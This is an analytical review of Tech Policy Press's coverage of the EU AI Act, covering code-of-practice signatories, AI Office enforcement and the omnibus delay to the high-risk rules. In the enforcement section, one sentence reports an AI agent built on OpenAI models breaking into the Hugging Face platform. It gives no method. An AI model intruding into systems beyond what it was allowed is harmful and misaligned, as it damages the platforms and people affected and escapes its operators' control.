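The wholesale retreat from the copyright chapter that Bertuzzi had described did not happen. One company, Elon Musk's xAI, signed only the safety and security chapter and must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. An older copy of the page lists 28. The current list drops eight of those names, all of little-known organisations, and adds one.

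*How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* reported that Meta refused to sign and said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". The Chinese developer DeepSeek has not signed either. Lazaro Cabrera and her co-authors had used it as their example of a company that might exploit the optional list.

A second code, on labelling AI-generated content, has attracted more signatures, with more than 180 organisations signed up by 31 July 2026. It supports Article 50, which requires providers to mark synthetic content so that machines can detect it, and requires those who publish deepfakes to label them. In *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, legal researcher Natalia Garina (2026) describes separate sections for providers and deployers, which organisations can sign independently. Providers combine several techniques, such as watermarks and metadata, because no single one meets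 all the Act's requirements. Garina is more careful about legal effect than the March 2025 article was, writing that following the code does not guarantee compliance, which the authorities still decide. The omnibus gave providers whose systems were already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add the marks.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to use its powers over providers of general-purpose models, including fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, Uuk (2026) presented the code as a way to update expectations without reopening the law. That depends on someone revising the code, and interface had listed an updating mechanism among the things the AI Office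 still had to create.

The office's size is another limit. A Commission official told Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that the office had 145 staff, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission had asked for 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget. The post of lead scientist, which Bertuzzi had described as vacant in July 2025, went to Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist.

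Joana Soares also reported that an AI agent running on two OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, days before the European Commission's enforcement powers took effect. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups that had urged the Commission to use its powers early, told her that regulators should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. She suggested starting with cyber risks, without neglecting biological risks and loss of control. Under the code, all three always count as systemic risks. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists threats to fundamental rights alongside them. The announcement names no company under investigation, but it introduces a confidential channel through which firms that build on a model can report its provider.

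## How did Tech Policy Press cover the plans to delay and simplify the Act?

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026 to the listed areas, such as hiring, and from August 2027 to regulated products. In November 2025, the Commission proposed the AI omnibus, which would postpone both dates and simplify other parts of the Act. None of the eight articles examined here on these plans argues for a delay. People at organisations that campaign on digital or human rights wrote five of them.

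### The calls for delay in 2025

In February 2025, Mügge and Saari (2025) asked in *The EU AI Policy Pivot* whether the EU was giving in to the Trump administration or deliberately loosening its rules to help European companies. The Commission had just shelved the AI Liability Directive, and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, had said the codes of practice would mostly "help and support" AI companies. Daniel Mügge is a professor at the University of Amsterdam. Leevi Saari was a doctoral candidate there and a fellow at the AI Now Institute.

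Mügge and Saari saw three forces at work. Advocates of competitiveness wanted deregulation, while advocates of digital sovereignty wanted governments to build up European technology, for example by buying from European suppliers. The EU's slow institutions held back both camps. Looser rules could therefore be a way to draw European firms into an industrial policy, and not necessarily a concession to Washington. Mügge and Saari did not settle which explanation was right. They thought officials were already weakening the AI Act "without changing its letter", and the omnibus later changed the text too.

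By June, the Commission was reportedly considering a postponement. In *Europe's Deregulatory Turn Puts the AI Act at Risk*, Laura Lazaro Cabrera (2025) of the Centre for Democracy and Technology (CDT) Europe called "simplification" a misnomer. The Commission had indicated that it would mainly target reporting duties. She pointed out that these include the duty to report serious incidents, which can reveal dangers that a company's earlier checks missed. She also feared a repeat of the EU's first simplification package, in which, by her account, lawmakers stripped corporate sustainability laws of their core purpose after consulting mostly industry.

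Lazaro Cabrera also answered the argument that the Act overlaps with other laws, above all the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). She noted that the Act already sets out how several of its duties fit with the GDPR, and that the Commission was preparing guidelines on the rest. This is a good reply to the claim that the laws conflict, but a weaker one to companies' complaint that they have to do similar paperwork twice.

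In August, Rodelli and Chander (2025) went further in *One Year On, EU AI Act Collides with New Political Reality*, rejecting the idea that lawmakers could balance rights against profit. Caterina Rodelli works at Access Now and Sarah Chander at the Equinox Initiative for Racial Justice. They were as worried about the Act's existing exceptions for police and migration authorities as about deregulation, because the EU was planning to spend much more on military and border technology. They also wrote that the Commission's agenda had "simplified" the Act, although the Commission had not yet proposed any amendment.

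### From the leaks to the proposal

The outlet's first news report among these pieces, Jahangir's (2025) *EU Set the Global Standard on Privacy and AI*, appeared on 10 November, nine days before the proposal. It drew on leaked drafts and on reporting by MLex, Reuters and the *Financial Times*. Much of it concerns the GDPR, which the wider Digital Omnibus would also amend. For the AI Act, Jahangir reported a possible one-year grace period for high-risk systems and no penalties until August 2027 for failing to label AI-generated content.

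Civil society groups were most alarmed that the drafts would have removed a registration duty. A provider that uses the Article 6 exception to treat its own system as not high-risk must still enter the system in a public EU database. Lazaro Cabrera had not mentioned this duty when she criticised the exception in June. Without the registrations, regulators and journalists would have had no list of the companies that had exempted themselves. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, told Jahangir that the existing requirements were already "the bare minimum".

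Jahangir made two factual slips. She wrote that the Act had entered into force "earlier this year", but it did so in August 2024. She also referred to a "new EU AI office", but the office already existed and the omnibus gave it more powers.

On the day of the proposal, Joshua Franco of Amnesty International illustrated the purpose of the high-risk rules with software that the Danish authorities use to look for benefit fraud (*Why Civil Society Is Sounding the Alarm on the EU's Omnibus Rollback*, Franco, 2025). The software flagged people with links to foreign countries or "unusual" living arrangements, and so disproportionately targeted people from migrant backgrounds. Franco was less exact in warning that the amendments would effectively let companies certify their own systems as safe. Article 6 already let companies judge whether a system was high-risk, and the leaked change would have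 removed the public record of that judgement. The outlet also listed a Perspective called *Digital Rights Are on the Chopping Block in the European Commission's Omnibus* under the same date, which may be the same article with an earlier headline.

Four days later, in the podcast episode *What Is Europe Trying to Achieve With Its Omnibus and Sovereignty Push?*, Jahangir (2025) interviewed Saari and Julia Smakman, a researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute. Jahangir began with the Commission's reason for the changes, that the laws had to work in practice, and then said critics called them the "biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in EU history". Both guests came from institutes whose staff had argued in 2023 for stricter rules on general-purpose models, and nobody from the Commission or from business took part.

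In December, Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal of European Digital Rights (EDRi), whom Jahangir had quoted in November, wrote a Perspective titled *The EU's Digital Omnibus Must Be Rejected by Lawmakers. Here is Why* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2025). Most of it is about the GDPR, but one passage discusses a new Article 4a of the AI Act, which allows companies to process sensitive data, such as data on health or race, to find and correct bias. She objected that the article covered many kinds of AI system, not only high-risk ones, and the adopted law keeps that extension. She also presented the deletion of Article 10(5) as part of weakening the rules, but the adopted law moves that paragraph's conditions into Article 4a. Under those conditions, a company may use the data only where strictly necessary and where synthetic or anonymised data would not do, and must delete it afterwards.

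By March 2026 the proposal was moving towards negotiations. Lazaro Cabrera and Maier (2026), in *Europe Is Looking To Water Down AI Protections. It Should Reinforce Them*, objected that nobody had used the reopening of the Act to help people harmed by AI systems. Anyone can complain to a regulator under the Act, but the regulator does not have to investigate or even reply. With the AI Liability Directive withdrawn, the revised Product Liability Directive offers another route to compensation. It lets courts order a company to disclose evidence, but only after the injured person has sued, so people must take on the cost and risk of a lawsuit before they can find out whether they have a case.

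### Systems already on the market

The most detailed report on the omnibus among these pieces is *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026), published on 2 April 2026, when Parliament and the Council had each adopted a position. Soares reported that both would postpone the high-risk rules to December 2027 or, for some systems, August 2028. She focused on how the delay would interact with Article 111, which exempts systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly. The Act had contained this exemption from the start, with a cut-off of 2 August 2026 for every high-risk system. The delay gave companies sixteen more months to qualify in the listed areas and two more years for products.

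Suppose, for example, that a company first sells software for ranking job applicants to a private employer in November 2027, just before the 2 December deadline. The high-risk rules do not apply to that software. They also do not apply to copies sold in 2029, provided the company has not significantly changed the design, because a recital in the EU's amending regulation makes the date of the first sale decisive. If the company instead first sells the same software in January 2028, it must have met all the high-risk requirements before the sale. Under the original timetable, the rules would have applied in both cases because both sales would have come after the deadline.

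The exemption also covers the employer, because the Act's term "operators" includes those who use a system as well as those who sell it. A rejected applicant probably could not use the Act to demand an explanation, although data protection and discrimination law would still apply. How long the exemption lasts depends on what counts as a significant change, which matters a great deal for frequently updated software.

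Systems intended for public authorities must eventually comply even if nobody changes them. Soares wrongly gives the deadline as 31 December 2030. Article 111 sets it at 2 August 2030, both in the original Act, as reproduced by the German consultancy DATUREX, and in the amended version. The December date appears in another paragraph of the same article, as Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows, and applies to AI components of the EU's own large IT systems, such as those for visas and border control. For something like the Danish benefits software, Soares's date is five months too late.

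Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, told Soares that the timetable gave companies "an incentive to put things on the market" early, especially the riskiest systems, since those carry the most obligations. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, expected some companies to exploit this. Laura Caroli warned that a hiring system sold before the deadline could stay outside the Act indefinitely. The text of the law does create this incentive, but how many companies would act on it was a guess. To keep the benefit, a company would also have to leave the system's design largely unchanged, which few AI developers would want to do for long.

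### Lobbying, product laws and nudifier apps

Soares also cited figures from Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl showing that 69% of Commission meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16% with NGOs. The two organisations concluded that the omnibus packages came from "corporate lobby groups' wish-lists". Vranken described one consultation with 11 or 12 participants, all but one from industry. At another event, the organisers used an electronic poll to ask which provisions were "unnecessarily burdensome and costly for industry".

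These figures show who had access, but access alone does not prove influence. Soares does not say which meetings the groups counted, and a law that regulates companies will lead to many meetings with them whatever the outcome. The poll is better evidence, because its question assumed that some provisions were too burdensome and asked an audience mostly from industry to name them. Vranken's organisation co-wrote the report, so his comments do not independently confirm it.

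Another dispute concerned products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices, machinery and toys. Industry groups wanted to free them from a second set of rules under the AI Act. Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, accepted that overlapping rules could be hard to manage, but feared that a move to sector-specific laws would delay technical standards and amount to deregulation. Lagodinsky pointed out that existing product laws contain no safeguards specific to AI. Caroli said that if a doll's chatbot told a child to do something harmful, nobody could hold the manufacturer accountable until lawmakers had updated the toy safety rules. Her claim goes too far, because Lazaro Cabrera and Maier had described the Product Liability Directive as a possible, though difficult, route to compensation.

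Parliament and the Council agreed on one new restriction, a ban on "nudifier" systems, which create intimate images of people without their consent. CDT Europe's researchers, including Maier, doubted it would be easy to apply. The drafts required "effective" safeguards without explaining what would be enough, and any system for checking consent could put people's privacy at risk. McNamara hoped the ban would start in July 2026, while the Council wanted about February 2027, which Caroli said would allow "almost one year of harm".

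### The case for delay

The official case for postponement is mainly practical. According to the amending regulation, the harmonised standards for companies, the national authorities and the arrangements for assessing products were all late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. CEPA's *The Washington Effect* reported in 2025 that several governments thought the timetable unrealistic, with core standards still in draft and some countries yet to appoint a regulator. A company would have had to guess what a future regulator would accept, and perhaps redo the work once the standards came out. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* added that late authorities and unclear coordination could lead to inconsistent rules across the EU.

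Supporters also argued that the changes would make Europe more competitive. In September 2024 a report by Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank, called for simpler and more consistent rules to strengthen Europe's economy. Some European leaders feared that the United States would pull ahead while Europe regulated. Companies said that the Act's risk categories were unclear and made businesses hesitate to adopt AI.

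These reasons support different remedies. If standards are missing, that is a good reason to wait for them, but not to shorten the public register or take a group of products out of the Act. If the requirements themselves are too heavy, delaying them only postpones the problem.

Tech Policy Press's pieces give this case little space. Mügge and Saari treat competitiveness as a serious position, and Lazaro Cabrera quotes OpenAI and a European industry initiative before arguing against them. Jahangir summarises the Commission's purpose and the Draghi report in a paragraph. Soares mentions that companies and regulators would get more time and reports the complaint about overlapping product laws. But neither Jahangir nor Soares quotes a company or a trade association, and none of the eight articles explains that the standards were late, which was the main official reason for the delay.

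### The agreement and what became of the warnings

Talks collapsed on 28 April 2026 over product laws, according to techUK's *EU AI Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026). Negotiators met again and reached a deal early on 7 May after about nine hours of talks. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (Matheson's *EU Parliament approves amendments to the AI Act*). The Council followed on 29 June, and the presidents of the two institutions signed the regulation on 8 July. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later (White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*), less than a week before the old deadline.

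| Rule | Original date | Amended date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in the listed areas | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | Unchanged |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on nudifier systems | None | 2 December 2026 |

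Critics got most of what they wanted on registration. Providers that exempt themselves must still enter their systems in the database, but the entry no longer includes a summary of their reasons or the countries where they sell the system. Lazaro Cabrera and Maier had warned about this kind of omission in March. An outsider can see that a company has claimed an exemption and on which legal condition, but must rely on an authority to obtain the company's full assessment.

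Machinery is the only product category that moved out of the Act's main high-risk rules. The Commission must add matching AI requirements to the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028, so the gap Lagodinsky feared will arise only if the Commission is late. The Commission can also lift individual duties for other products whose own laws protect people equally well. Toys stay under the Act, but the chatbot in Caroli's doll would be high-risk only if its failure endangered health or safety and the toy needed an outside assessment.

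The nudifier ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, between the two dates under discussion in April. It covers systems designed to make such images, and systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them if the provider has not built in reasonable safeguards. Users break it only if they set out to make the images. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. The recitals give examples of safeguards, such as filters and training a model to refuse, which addresses part of CDT Europe's criticism. They also require systems intended for intimate images to have a reliable way to collect and prove consent, but give no method for doing this without creating the privacy risks the researchers described.

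Lawmakers did not act on two other warnings. They kept the exemption for existing systems, and the new recital on first sales settles a possible doubt in the companies' favour. They also left the articles on complaints and explanations unchanged, so people harmed by AI have no stronger means of redress under the Act than before.

Outside Tech Policy Press, opinion on the changes varied more. According to an article in Lawfare, the Commission's proposal made only minor modifications and left fundamental protections in place. After the May deal, Amnesty International, EDRi, Access Now and other groups urged lawmakers to reject the text, which they said should never have been proposed. Three of Tech Policy Press's guest authors worked for those groups. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) objected for the opposite reason. Raposo considered the Act's demands on high-risk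 systems excessive and called the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they only gave the EU more time.

Soares's April report is the latest of these pieces to be mainly about the omnibus. Her later article on the AI Office's new powers is about general-purpose models, whose rules the omnibus did not postpone.
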